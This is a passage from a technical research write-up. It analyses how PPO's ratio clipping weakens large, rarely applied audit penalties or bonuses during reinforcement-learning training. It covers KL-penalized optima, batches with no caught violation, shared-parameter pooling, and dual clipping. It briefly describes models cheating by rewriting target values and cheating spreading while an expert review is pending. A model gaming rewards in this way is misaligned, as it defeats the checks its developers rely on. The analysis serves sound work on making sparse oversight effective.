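| K = 40, q = 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 16% |

The simple model is nearly accurate for the clipped sample, because the clip usually stops the sample before r has fallen far. The model overstates how far the sample would move without the clip. With four steps at an audit rate of 1%, the average movement would be only 61% of that under full checking even if PPO had no clip, and the clip lowers this to 25%. Roughly half of the shortfall therefore comes from reusing the batch as r shrinks. For a rewarded output, r rises instead, so the steps grow until the clip stops them.

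### After the audited sample has switched off

In a real network the samples share parameters, so the policy keeps moving after an audited sample has lost its gradient. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, with one caught violation and a one-parameter policy, the first step takes that violation past its clipping bound. The remaining samples are the 99 missed violations and the 900 compliant outputs, which all have advantages of +0.1.

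Let p be the current violation rate. The missed violations have a ratio of p/0.1, and their combined gradient is 99 × p(1 − p), which raises the violation rate. The compliant outputs have a ratio of (1 − p)/0.9, and their combined gradient is −100 × p(1 − p), which lowers it. The sum is

−p(1 − p),

or about −0.04 at a violation rate of 4.3%. On the first step the caught violation alone contributed −89.91. The remaining epochs therefore leave the policy almost where the first step put it. They neither repeat the penalty nor undo it.

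This near-balance depends on the critic's errors being similar for violations and compliant outputs. If the critic had predicted an average reward of −0.2 instead of −0.1, every output without a caught violation would have had an advantage of +0.2, and both terms would have doubled, leaving the sum still small. But if the errors differ, one group outweighs the other. At a violation rate of 4.3%, an advantage of +0.2 for the missed violations and +0.1 for the compliant outputs gives a sum of about +4. Over several epochs, such a gradient would push the violation rate back up, and the caught violation would contribute no opposing gradient until its ratio rose back above 0.8.

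Wang, He and colleagues found that, in a network with many parameters, the rest of the batch can also push a switched-off sample's ratio further outside the clip range. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* measured the ratios on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With a clip range of 0.1, which performed best, and a learning rate that decayed to zero, they still ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. Adding epochs made the ratios grow without bound.

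Momentum partly offsets the clip's effect on an audited sample. Suppose the optimizer keeps 90% of its previous velocity at each step, with K = 4 and an audit rate of 1%, where the gradient is active only once. If the first step moves the sample by 1 unit, the four steps move it by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44 units. Without the clip, the gradient would be active on all four steps, and the total would be 9.05 units. The sample therefore retains 38% of its unclipped movement, compared with 25% without momentum. However, the extra movement follows an old gradient and carries the ratio down to 0.18, when the clip should have stopped it near 0.8.

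### Minibatch order

The floor of 1/K assumes that a sample's ratio is still 1 when PPO first uses it, which is true only for samples in the first minibatch. In the robotics setup, with 32 minibatches per epoch, PPO has already updated the policy 31 times before it reaches the last minibatch of the first epoch. A sample there may have a ratio above 1, which makes its first gradient slightly larger than under the plain policy gradient, or below 1, which makes it smaller. If the ratio has already passed the clipping bound, the sample contributes nothing on its first visit, and its retained share can be zero.

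Caught violations are especially prone to this because an earlier caught violation may already have lowered their ratios. In a batch of 2,048 outputs with a violation rate of 10% and an audit rate of 1%, the expected number of caught violations is about 2, and about 61% of batches contain at least two. With the one-parameter policy and step size from the earlier example, the first caught violation lowers the ratio of every violation to about 0.43. A second one in a later minibatch is then clipped and contributes no gradient. If the shuffle put both in the same minibatch, which has a probability of about 3%, both would contribute at full weight. The shuffle alone can therefore change the size of the push by a factor of two.

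The calculations so far have left out advantage normalization, which also depends on the minibatch. The PPO pseudocode from Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues subtracts each minibatch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. In a minibatch of 64 where one output has a large penalty and the other 63 have equal advantages, the penalized output's normalized advantage is about −7.9 whether the original penalty was 10 or 1,000, because the value depends only on the number of samples. Normalization therefore removes the effect of the audit rate before PPO computes any ratio. In a minibatch without a caught violation, it also reduces the equal advantages of +0.1 to zero.

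### Labels and weights

PPO's clipped objective has the same gradient as a weighted classification problem, and this gives a compact way to see which part of an advantage the clip preserves. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, write the loss for one sample as

|A| × max( 0, ε − sign(A) × (r − 1) ).

This is a hinge loss, best known from support vector machines, which try to place each point on the correct side of a dividing line by some margin. Only points that fall short of the margin add to the loss. In PPO the label is the sign of the advantage, the classifier's score is r − 1, the margin is ε, and the size of the advantage is the weight of the example. Subtracting the hinge loss from A + ε|A|, the ceiling in Liu's formula, gives the clipped surrogate, which equals rA before the margin and A + ε|A| after it.

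When every sample can reach its margin, the weights affect only how fast training gets there. They affect the final result only when samples conflict through shared parameters, because then the loss cannot be zero for all of them.

Inverse-probability scaling depends on the weights, and rare audits give most violations the wrong label. Under full checking, all 100 violations in the example have the label −1 and a weight of 0.9. With 1% audits, one has the label −1 and a weight of 99.9, while the other 99 have the label +1 and a weight of 0.1. The average of label times weight is still −0.9. But if PPO ran until every sample had reached its margin, the final ratios would depend only on the labels. With one parameter per sample, the caught violation would end at a ratio of 0.8 and every other output, violation or not, at 1.2. The gap between the average log-ratios of violations and compliant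 outputs would be 0.004, which is the 0.405 gap under full checking multiplied by the audit rate.

Real runs stop long before that point. With the step size from the first table, a missed violation with a weight of 0.1 would need about 300 steps to reach a ratio of 1.2. After a few epochs, the heavy samples have reached their endpoint while the light ones have barely moved, and this difference in speed preserves the audit's influence.

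Huang, Hsieh and colleagues use the hinge loss to explain why PPO tolerates errors in its advantages. They argue that a learned critic tends to get the sign wrong only when the true advantage is close to zero, and that such samples have little weight. With rare audits, the samples with the wrong sign also have little weight, but their true advantages are not close to zero. A missed violation has a true advantage of −0.9, and there are 99 missed violations for every caught one. Their weights add up to 9.9, about a tenth of the caught violation's 99.9, and they are still active after the caught violation's loss has reached zero.

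An earlier version of the paper, *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021), includes a lemma about the signs of advantages. If a new policy raises the probability only of actions with positive advantages and lowers it only for those with negative ones, it is at least as good as the old policy in every state, whatever the size of the advantages. The weights are still needed because the lemma concerns true advantages. Under rare audits, the recorded sign is wrong for almost every violation, and nothing else in the batch would correct it.

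Huang, Hsieh and colleagues also prove that a variant of PPO approaches the best policy at a rate of 1/√T over T iterations, and that ε affects only the constant in front. They explain that the clip range changes how many inner updates take effect, not the size of each one, which matches the retained-share formula. Their fastest rate uses a step size that shrinks as 1/√T with a fixed number of inner updates, so for any fixed audit rate, s would eventually become small enough for every step to count. The result does not conflict with the losses in the tables, which come from step sizes that are large relative to the audit rate.

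The effect of importance weights also fades in ordinary classifier training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the network's predictions early in training, but the effect mostly disappeared after enough epochs. This took hundreds of epochs on a fixed dataset, whereas a PPO sample can lose its weight after one step, and the process starts again with each new batch, when the ratios are back at 1.

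## When the same behaviour appears many times in a batch

A caught violation that acts mostly alone stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio reaches the clipping bound. But a batch usually contains many samples of the same behaviour, and audits catch only some of them. If these samples all have the same probability, they also have the same ratio, and their gradients add up before that ratio reaches the bound. This could restore some of the weight that clipping removes.

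### The average slope for one action

Take a single action that occurs many times in the data, each time with a different advantage because the audit draws differ. Let A⁺ be the average of its positive advantages, counting every negative one as 0, and let A⁻ be the average of its negative advantages, counting every positive one as 0. The ordinary average advantage is then A⁺ + A⁻. Liu shows that the clipped surrogate, averaged over the draws, is

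min(r, 1 + ε) × A⁺ + max(r, 1 − ε) × A⁻.

This function consists of three straight pieces. For the violation in the running example, their slopes are as follows.

| Range of the ratio r | Slope | Full checking | 1% audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.8 | A⁺ | 0 | +0.099 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | A⁺ + A⁻ | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Above 1.2 | A⁻ | −0.9 | −0.999 |

Inside the clip range the slope is the average advantage, which is −0.9 in both columns, so the audit keeps its full weight there.

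However, the size of the average advantage affects only how fast the ratio moves, not where it ends up. Liu proves that the best ratio is 1 − ε when the average is negative and 1 + ε when it is positive, so an average of −0.009 leads to the same ratio as an average of −0.9.

Below 0.8 the two columns differ. Under full checking the slope is zero, so every ratio from 0 to 0.8 is equally good. Under audits the slope is +0.099, so 0.8 is the single best ratio and training raises any lower ratio towards it. This slope comes from the missed violations, which have an advantage of +0.1. Below 0.8 they are wrong-way samples and keep their gradient, while clipping removes the gradient of the caught one.

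Liu lists noisy advantages among the reasons PPO's ratios stay moderate in practice, since an extreme ratio does not improve the objective for an action whose advantage changes sign from sample to sample. When audits are rare, a violation's advantage changes sign depending on whether the sample was audited, so the same mechanism limits how much an update reduces the violation's probability.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive the same pattern for a different kind of noise. They study a checker that, with probability p, inverts the scores of a whole group of answers and so turns each advantage A into −A. For one token, the expected clipped surrogate is

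(1 − 2p) × (the noise-free surrogate) − p|A| × D(r),

where D(r) is the distance from r to the clip range, and is zero inside it. Inside the range the noise only weakens the signal by the factor 1 − 2p. Outside, the second term pulls the ratio back toward the range. At p = 1/2 the scores carry no information, yet the pull remains.

### The full solution with a KL penalty

An action's best ratio also depends on the other actions, because the probabilities must add up to one. Liu solves this larger problem for the clipped surrogate minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one. Each action's ratio is

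exp( (A⁺ + A⁻ − λ) / β ), held between a floor and a ceiling.

The constant λ, which makes the probabilities sum to one, acts as a price on probability, and an action has to earn more than λ to gain any. The bounds are

- floor: the smaller of 1 − ε and exp( (A⁺ − λ) / β ),
- ceiling: the larger of 1 + ε and exp( (A⁻ − λ) / β ).

The ratio usually settles at 1 − ε or 1 + ε. Liu calls the clipping "leaky" when the exponential determines the ratio instead, because the ratio can then settle outside the clip range. For a penalized action, this happens when its positive advantages are too small relative to λ to hold the ratio at 1 − ε.

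### The running example, solved

Let β = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, with the same starting violation rate of 10%. The only actions are violating and complying, so the update only determines how much probability moves from violating to complying. The numbers below are exact optima for this problem in the limit of unlimited data, where every average equals its expected value.

While the violations' ratio is between 1 and 0.8, each unit of probability moved from violations to compliant outputs gains 1.0, with 0.9 from fewer violations and 0.1 from more compliant outputs. The KL penalty per unit is β times the fall in the log-odds of a violation. At a ratio of 0.8, where the violation rate is 8%, that penalty is 0.01 × 0.245 = 0.00245. Both full checking and audits therefore easily bring the rate down to 8%.

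Below a violation rate of 8%, the gain under full checking drops from 1.0 to 0.1. The violations' term is flat there, but the compliant outputs have an advantage of +0.1 and their ratio cannot rise far enough to be clipped. This gain is still about 40 times the KL penalty, so the violation rate keeps falling until the penalty reaches 0.1, when the log-odds have fallen by 10 and the rate is about 5 in a million.

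With 1% audits, compliant outputs have a slope of +0.1 and violations have a slope of +0.099, so the net push away from violations is only 0.001. This is less than the KL penalty of 0.00245, so the optimal violation rate is exactly 8%. In Liu's formula, λ is just under 0.1 under both full checking and 1% audits. The exponential floor is about 0.00005 under full checking, so the ratio falls below the clipping limit of 0.8. Under audits the exponential floor is 0.92, so the ratio stays at 0.8.

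At an audit rate of q, the gain below the floor is 0.1 × q, and the optimum falls below 8% only if q is above about 2.5%.

| Audit rate | Gain per unit below 8% | Optimal violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (full checking) | 0.1 | 0.0005% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.07% |
| 20% | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| 2% | 0.002 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.001 | 8% |

Every row in the table has the same average advantage, so the results differ only because of the clip. Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, solves the case with a KL penalty and no clip. Only the average advantage matters in that case, so the solution would multiply the odds of a violation by exp(−1.0/β), or e⁻¹⁰⁰, at every audit rate.

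The comparison also depends on β. When β is above about 4.1, the penalty keeps the optimum inside the clip range, and audits match full checking exactly. Between 0.41 and 4.1, both stop at 8%. Below 0.41, full checking goes below 8%, but 1% audits do so only when β is below about 0.004. Wang and colleagues train with a KL weight of 0.005 on rewards scaled to unit spread, but their penalty measures distance from the starting model rather than the previous policy, so these thresholds do not apply directly to their setup.

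Without a KL penalty, nothing stops the violation rate from falling to 0. By Liu's theorem for this case, an action's best ratio is 0 whenever A⁺ is below λ. Here λ is 0.1, and A⁺ is 0 under full checking and 0.099 under 1% audits, so the optimal violation rate is 0 under both schemes.

Reaching the optimum takes much longer under audits, because the push below 8% is a hundred times weaker. For a batch of 1,000 outputs and steps a tenth the size of those in the earlier example, going from 8% to 4% takes about 140 gradient steps under full checking and about 14,000 under audits. The audited optimum is also sensitive to small errors in the critic. If they gave the missed violations an advantage of 0.102 instead of 0.1, A⁺ would exceed λ, and the optimum would jump from 0 back to 8%.

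Given these step counts, comparing the optima exaggerates the difference between rare audits and full checking in ordinary PPO. A run with only a few epochs would not take 140 steps below the floor, so full checking would also stop near 8%. With one shared ratio, few epochs, and at least one caught violation in each batch, rare audits would do nearly as well as full checking.

### Shifting every advantage

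Adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change the expected gradient in plain policy gradient methods, so a critic that is wrong by the same amount for every output does no harm on average. Liu points out that this isn't true of the clipped objective. The constant still changes the gradient from active samples, but not from samples whose gradient clipping has set to zero.

Subtracting 0.1 from every advantage in the running example gives compliant outputs an advantage of 0 and fully checked violations an advantage of −1. The two still differ by 1.0, but below the floor nothing pushes the violation rate down any more. The optimal violation rate under full checking therefore rises from 5 in a million to 8%, where the KL penalty holds it.

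Full checking therefore has a very low optimum because compliant outputs have a small positive advantage. Under audits, missed violations cancel the push from that advantage.

Liu illustrates the effect with actions whose average advantages rise linearly, with normally distributed noise. When β = 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, no bound leaks. Adding 0.2 to every advantage makes one bound leak, as does subtracting 0.2. A critic error of this size would be enough to change which actions leave the range.

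### Batches without a caught violation

Liu averages over all possible audit draws, but PPO reuses the same draw in every epoch. Plesner and colleagues note that their formula also holds only for a fixed policy, not across repeated steps on one batch.

The batch-reuse term in Su and colleagues' convergence bound shrinks only when the number of sampled trajectories exceeds about a quarter of the number of possible trajectories. A batch of language-model outputs is always far smaller than that, so the term stays at its maximum.

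For audits, the most important chance outcome is a batch with no caught violations. With n violations and an audit rate of q, this has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 100 violations, that is 37% at an audit rate of 1% and 90% at 0.1%. Without a caught violation, nothing pushes the policy in either direction.

A larger fine does not make a batch more likely to contain a caught violation. In plain policy-gradient training, it makes up for the batches without one, because the rare batches with a caught violation produce a proportionally larger step. With clipping and small steps, a batch with one caught violation moves the shared ratio to 0.8 whether the fine is 100 or 1,000, so a larger fine no longer makes up for the other batches.

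The next table follows the violation rate from 10% to below 1% in batches of 1,000 outputs. It assumes that every batch with at least one caught violation lowers the rate by 20% and that every other batch leaves it unchanged, so the policy needs 11 batches with a catch. These batches become rarer as the rate falls because there are fewer violations to catch, only about 10 per batch at a rate of 1%.

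| Audit rate | Chance of no caught violation at the start | Average number of batches needed | Audits used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 11 | 11,000 |
| 10% | below 0.01% | 12 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 37% | 48 | 480 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 430 | 430 |

Lowering the audit rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of batches by nine but hardly changes the number of audits. Because of the clip, training with very rare audits needs many more generated outputs and training steps. A developer might accept that if only expert time is limited.

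Collecting more outputs per batch also helps, unlike raising the fine. A 95% chance of catching at least one violation requires about 3/q violations in the batch, where q is the audit rate. If 10% of outputs are violations, that means about 3,000 outputs at an audit rate of 1% and 30,000 at 0.1%.

Actual batches can be smaller than this. Wang and colleagues used 64 prompts with 8 outputs each, or 512 outputs per step. Their lowest audit rate was 2%, which gives about 10 audits per step. They set the tolerance for overly generous scores so that 10% of the starting model's outputs exceeded it. Early in training, a step would then contain about one fined output on average, and about 36% of steps would contain none. At their audit rate of 20%, almost every step would contain a fine. Without a ratio clip, though, their rare large fines could still have their full effect.

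### Pooling through shared parameters

So far, we have treated all violations as sharing one probability. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and its state at each token consists of the prompt and everything written so far. Two outputs therefore share a state only if they answer the same prompt, and only up to the first token where they differ. Huang and colleagues assume that no state occurs twice in a batch in the tabular version of their convergence proof. They consider this assumption mild because most problems have far more states than actions.

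In a language model, then, most violations have their own ratios, and pooling can only happen through the network's parameters. A step that makes one violation less likely also makes similar violations less likely. If a violation's own gradient lowers its log-ratio by 1, the same step lowers another violation's log-ratio by the overlap ρ. The case solved above has ρ = 1, and the previous section's model, with one parameter per sample, has ρ = 0.

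Suppose a batch contains m caught violations, and the steps are small enough for each to stop exactly at a ratio of 0.8. Each one's log-ratio falls through its own gradient and through those of the other m − 1. A violation that no audit caught, including one the model has not written yet, falls only through the overlap, by

0.223 × mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

This calculation leaves out the compliant outputs, the small upward push from the missed violations, and the factor r. It gives the following reductions in the probability of an uncaught violation.

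| Caught violations in the batch | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 100 | 20% | 19% | 11% |

The formula does not include the size of the fine. Without the clip, one violation caught at an audit rate of 1% would push down the probability of the others about as hard as 100 violations under full checking. With the clip and an overlap of 0.1, the caught violation lowers their probability by 2.2% instead of 19%. Large steps would increase the effect, since a caught violation that overshoots its bound also lowers the probability of the others further.

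The overlap presumably depends on how alike the violations are. When a model cheats with the same trick on every prompt, as in Li and colleagues' puzzles where it rewrites the target value, one caught case may teach it much about the rest. When the violations have little in common, one case would teach it less, and ten modest penalties would do far more than one large one.

Shared parameters also spread noise. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyse random rewards that are independent of the output and symmetric around zero in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy with one parameter per state and action, the unclipped gradient averages to zero, as it should when the rewards contain no information.

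Outside the clip range, only samples whose ratio has moved against the sign of their advantage still contribute a gradient. This gradient makes actions with ratios below the floor more likely and those with ratios above the ceiling less likely. Park and colleagues show that, when the actions outside the range are rarer than average, the floor makes the policy's choices more varied and the ceiling makes them less varied. They attribute this condition to pretrained language models concentrating probability on a few tokens.

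To first order in the policy change, the strength of this bias depends on the average positive advantage, written A⁺ in Liu's notation. Inverse-probability scaling doesn't change that average. It is 0.5 when a judge checks every output and assigns +1 or −1 at random, and also 0.5 when the judge checks 1% of outputs and assigns +100 or −100 at random. But the larger rewards can push a ratio out of the clipping range in a single step, where the smaller ones would have kept it inside and produced no bias.

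Some evidence from language models suggests that noise averages out across prompts. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems, with several answers per problem in each step. In some runs, each time a problem came up, they inverted the test results for all its answers with a fixed probability. Inverting the results consistently rewards the wrong answers, so any correction has to come from other problems or from later visits to the same one.

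At inversion rates up to 20%, the average validation score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 reached without noise, though the 95% interval at the 20% rate was wider, from −2.9 to +1.8 points. At 40%, the best score fell by about 8 points.

Random audits are more like a second kind of noise in the same experiments, where each answer was inverted independently. At a rate of 10%, this noise gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.883 for group-wide inversion. In a second model, the scores were 0.835 and 0.895. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting. Inversion also roughly preserves the size of the advantage, so the runs test whether errors average out across problems, but they lack the hundredfold weights that make the clip bind so early for audited samples.

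## Why large penalties and large bonuses are treated differently

In the examples so far, the judge penalizes violations. A developer could instead give a bonus when an audit finds something good, and under the plain policy gradient the argument for scaling applies equally to penalties and bonuses. PPO treats them differently because its clip range is symmetric around a ratio of 1, while a probability can fall by any factor but can rise only until it reaches 100%.

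### How far one update can go

A capped update is one that leaves the sample's ratio exactly at the clip bound. With ε = 0.2, a capped penalty multiplies an output's probability by 0.8, and a capped bonus multiplies it by 1.2. The penalty changes the log-probability by −0.223 and the bonus by only +0.182, so a tenfold fall takes about 10 capped updates and a tenfold rise about 13. One capped penalty followed by one capped bonus leaves the probability at 96% of where it started, and ten such pairs leave it at 66%.

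The smaller allowance also means that the clip binds at a higher audit rate for bonuses than for penalties. In the model with one parameter per sample, four epochs and a step of 0.005, the clip began to remove weight from penalties at audit rates below 6.7% and from bonuses at rates below 8.2%.

Bounds of 0.8 and 1.25 would make the downward and upward moves equal in proportion. Some language-model training methods use bounds that favour bonuses. DAPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, keeps the lower bound at 0.8 and typically raises the upper bound to 1.28, so that the policy can move further toward good tokens without suppressing bad ones too strongly. *NGRPO* (2025), a method for learning from questions that the model always gets wrong, uses 0.84 and 1.24.

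| Bounds | Log-probability change, penalty | Log-probability change, bonus | Capped updates for a tenfold fall | Capped updates for a tenfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 and 1.2 (standard) | −0.223 | +0.182 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 0.8 and 1.28 (DAPO) | −0.223 | +0.247 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.84 and 1.24 (NGRPO) | −0.174 | +0.215 | 13.2 | 10.7 |

*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also favours one side, but it keeps the clipping bounds and gives good and bad outputs different weights. This does little for a heavily scaled sample, because changing its weight does not move the bound.

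Without the clip, the asymmetry would be reversed, because the factor r in the gradient shrinks as a penalty takes effect and grows as a bonus does. Suppose the one-parameter policy from the earlier example is trained with the same step size on a single audited sample, whose advantage is −99.9 or +99.9. One step lowers the probability of the penalized behaviour to 4.3% or raises that of the rewarded behaviour to 21%. A second unclipped step would lower the penalized behaviour only to 2.9%, with less than half the original gradient, but would raise the rewarded one to 60%, with nearly twice the original gradient. The clip cancels the second step in both cases, which prevents a much larger change for the bonus.

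### The running example with a bonus

Now suppose the behaviour with 10% probability is desirable. It earns +1 when every sample is checked, or +100 when a 1% audit finds it, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.1, which is the baseline.

| Output | Chance, given the output | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, full checking | 1 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Other, full checking | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
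| Good, audit misses it (q = 1%) | 0.99 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Good, audit finds it (q = 1%) | 0.01 | 100 | +99.9 |
| Other, audited or not (q = 1%) | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Every advantage is the exact negative of its counterpart in the penalty example. If PPO treated bonuses and penalties symmetrically, the probability of the good behaviour would rise as much as the probability of the violation fell.

Liu's solution for the clipped surrogate with a KL penalty gives the optimum, again with a KL weight of 0.01 and unlimited data. Each unit of probability moved toward the good behaviour gains 1.0 up to a ratio of 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 12%. The KL penalty at that point is 0.002 per unit, so both full checking and audits reach 12%.

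Under full checking, the good behaviour's own term is flat once its probability passes 12%. The other outputs still have an advantage of −0.1, so taking probability away from them still gains 0.1 per unit, and the KL penalty is too small to stop it. Their term goes flat only when they reach their own bound, a ratio of 0.8, where their probability has fallen from 90% to 72%. The good behaviour therefore ends at 28%, a ratio of 2.8, which is far outside the clip range.

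With 1% audits, good outputs that the audits miss have an advantage of −0.1. Above the ceiling, they are wrong-way samples and keep their gradient, so the good behaviour has a slope of −0.099. Moving more probability to it then gives a net gain of 0.001 per unit, which is less than the KL penalty of 0.002, so the optimum stays at 12%.

| Audit rate | Penalized behaviour, starting at 10% | Rewarded behaviour, starting at 10% |
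| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (full checking) | 0.0005% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.07% | 28% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 28% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 23% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 15% |
| 2% | 8% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 12% |

The optima for penalties and bonuses differ mainly at high audit rates. Under full checking, the log-odds of the penalized behaviour fall by 10, while those of the rewarded behaviour rise by only 1.25. With 1% audits, the changes are nearly equal in size, at −0.245 and +0.205. These are about 2% of the full-checking change for the penalty and 16% for the bonus. The bonus's percentage is higher only because the clip had already limited its effect under full checking.

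Clipping treats large penalties and large bonuses differently because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how high a ratio can go. In the penalty example, the compliant outputs start at 90%, so their ratio cannot reach 1.2. Clipping therefore never removes their gradient, and they keep drawing probability away from violations. In the bonus example, the outputs that start at 90% have a negative advantage. Their ratio can always fall below 0.8, and clipping then removes their gradient.

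As before, a few epochs would not reach these optima. With a batch of 1,000 outputs, steps of 0.001 times the summed gradient, and no KL penalty, going from 12% to 28% takes about 70 steps under full checking and about 7,000 with 1% audits.

### Rewarding the common behaviour

A developer can often enforce a rule by either penalizing violations or rewarding compliance. With full checking, a penalty of 1 for violations and a bonus of 1 for compliance produce the same advantages, +0.1 for compliance and −0.9 for violations. With rare audits, the advantages differ because scaling increases either the penalty on audited violations or the bonus on audited compliant outputs.

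Suppose a judge audits 1% of outputs and gives a reward of 100 to each compliant output it audits and 0 to every other output. If 90% of outputs comply, the average reward is 0.9. An audited compliant output has an advantage of +99.1, and every other output has an advantage of −0.9, whether or not it complies. Every violation therefore has a negative advantage, which is the correct sign, even if the judge never audits it.

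With bonuses, the clip also cannot remove the gradient from the heavily scaled samples, because compliant behaviour starts at 90% and its probability cannot rise enough to reach the clip limit. Below a violation rate of 8%, the violations' term is flat, but compliant behaviour still has an average advantage of +0.1, as under full checking. With a KL weight of 0.01, the optimal violation rate is therefore 0.0005%, the same as under full checking, whereas fines at the same audit rate only reduced it to 8%.

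The first gradient step is also less noisy with large bonuses than with large penalties. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 100 violations, about 9 of the 900 compliant outputs are audited, and each adds −10 to the summed gradient. The probability that no compliant output is audited is about 0.01%, compared with a 37% probability that no violation is caught. The expert does the same amount of work in both schemes.

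This advantage depends on all compliant outputs sharing one probability, so that raising that probability lowers the violation rate. If the outputs shared no parameters, the same update would make nine particular answers more likely and the other 991 slightly less likely, including the 891 compliant ones that nobody checked. The policy would learn nothing about the rule. A language model falls between these two cases.

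Even with one shared probability, the gain below 8% holds only on average. Once clipping has removed the violations' gradient, the remaining gradient depends on how many compliant outputs the audits selected. In about 46% of batches, the audits select eight or fewer, and the remaining gradient then pushes the policy toward more violations.

### Penalties on outputs that have become more likely

A sample whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its gradient outside the clip range, and its term in the objective is rA. For a bonus, this term cannot fall below zero because r cannot. For a penalty, it keeps falling as r grows, until the output's probability reaches 100%. The ratio can reach at most 10 for an output that started at 10%, but up to a million for one that started at one in a million.

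Where clipping does not apply, the gradient also scales with the ratio of new to old probability. If a good output has dropped to a tenth of its old probability, the gradient from a bonus is a tenth of its original size, whereas a penalty on a bad output that has become ten times as likely produces a gradient up to ten times as large. An advantage of −99.9 can then have the effect of one of −999.

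Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a limit on such penalties. They trained agents for one-on-one matches in *Honor of Kings*, a multiplayer battle game, on 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 graphics chips. At that scale, the training data came from many earlier versions of the policy, so some ratios were very large before the first gradient step. Their dual-clipped objective for a negative advantage is

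max( min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ), cA ), with c > 1.

The dual clip adds a term that puts a floor of cA under a penalized sample's contribution. Once r exceeds c, the contribution stays at cA and its gradient is zero, so the sample has a nonzero gradient only for ratios between 1 − ε and c. The resulting agents defeated top professional players, though this was achieved by the whole system and not by the dual clip alone.

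Abdi, Malakoutian and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics*, made a similar change the same year while training a policy to control 210 simulated muscle fibres around the lower spine. They observed that a ratio is bounded below by zero, which restrains updates from positive advantages but not from negative ones. For a negative advantage they replaced the objective with

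clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + β) × A,

where β sets the upper bound and is unrelated to the KL weight above. If β equals ε, a penalized sample loses its gradient on both sides of the usual range. That removes PPO's minimum for penalties, and PPO failed in Wang, He and colleagues' tests without the minimum. A larger β leaves more room for correction. Abdi and colleagues compared their trained policy with a conventional numerical solver, which does not isolate the effect of the bound.

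Dual clipping is now also used in language-model training. *ASPO Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization*, a post about a related method, reproduces code from the Verl library that includes it. The code first limits the log-ratio to between −20 and 20, which still allows a ratio of about 485 million, so nearly all of the limit on wrong-way penalties comes from the dual clip. The documentation page *Dual-Clip PPO* gives c = 3.

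Neither limit directly undoes inverse-probability scaling. The floor cA is proportional to the advantage, so with c = 3 it is −2.7 for a violation under full checking and −299.7 for one caught by a 1% audit. Between ratios of 0.8 and 3, the violation caught by the audit still has 111 times the gradient of the fully checked one. The limits do remove the penalty entirely when the violation has become much more common. The next table gives the number that multiplies ∇ log π for a violation with an advantage of −99.9.

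| Ratio when PPO processes the sample | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard PPO | 0 | −99.9 | −199.8 | −399.6 |
| Dual clip, c = 3 | 0 | −99.9 | −199.8 | 0 |
| Abdi and colleagues' bound, β = 0.2 | 0 | −99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio limited to at most 1 | −69.9 | −99.9 | −99.9 | −99.9 |

A fresh sample starts at a ratio of 1, and its own large penalty soon lowers it, so these limits rarely matter for the first audited violation in a batch. They can matter when the expert is slow. Suppose a model cheats in 2% of its outputs when an output goes to the expert, and training continues during the review. If cheating has risen to 7% when the verdict arrives, the ratio is 3.5. Standard PPO would apply the penalty at 3.5 times its scaled size, but dual clipping with c = 3 would discard it, even though the audit had found a form of cheating that was spreading quickly.

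Large bonuses in the same batch can have a similar effect. In the one-parameter example, a single audited bonus raised a behaviour's ratio to 2.14 in one step. If a later minibatch contains an audited violation that shares this probability, Abdi and colleagues' bound with β = 0.2 stops the violation from contributing to the update, whereas the dual clip at c = 3 lets it contribute at more than twice its original strength.

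The method in the last row of the table avoids both problems by limiting the weight without flattening the objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such a method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, which restricts the ratio to between 0 and 1 for negative rewards and does not apply it to positive ones. A penalty on an output that has become more likely therefore keeps its scaled size instead of being multiplied or discarded. The penalty also stays active when the ratio falls below 0.8, so the method lacks PPO's protection against moving the policy too far.

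Bonuses have the opposite problem, because a good output that has become rare has little effect on the update. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) argues that weighting by r suits penalties reasonably well but gives too much weight to good tokens that are already likely. Its method inverts the ratio for positive advantages, so good tokens get more weight as they become rarer. Bonuses can then become as extreme as standard PPO's penalties on bad tokens that have become more likely, so the method needs a dual clip for bonuses too.

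### Where the probability goes

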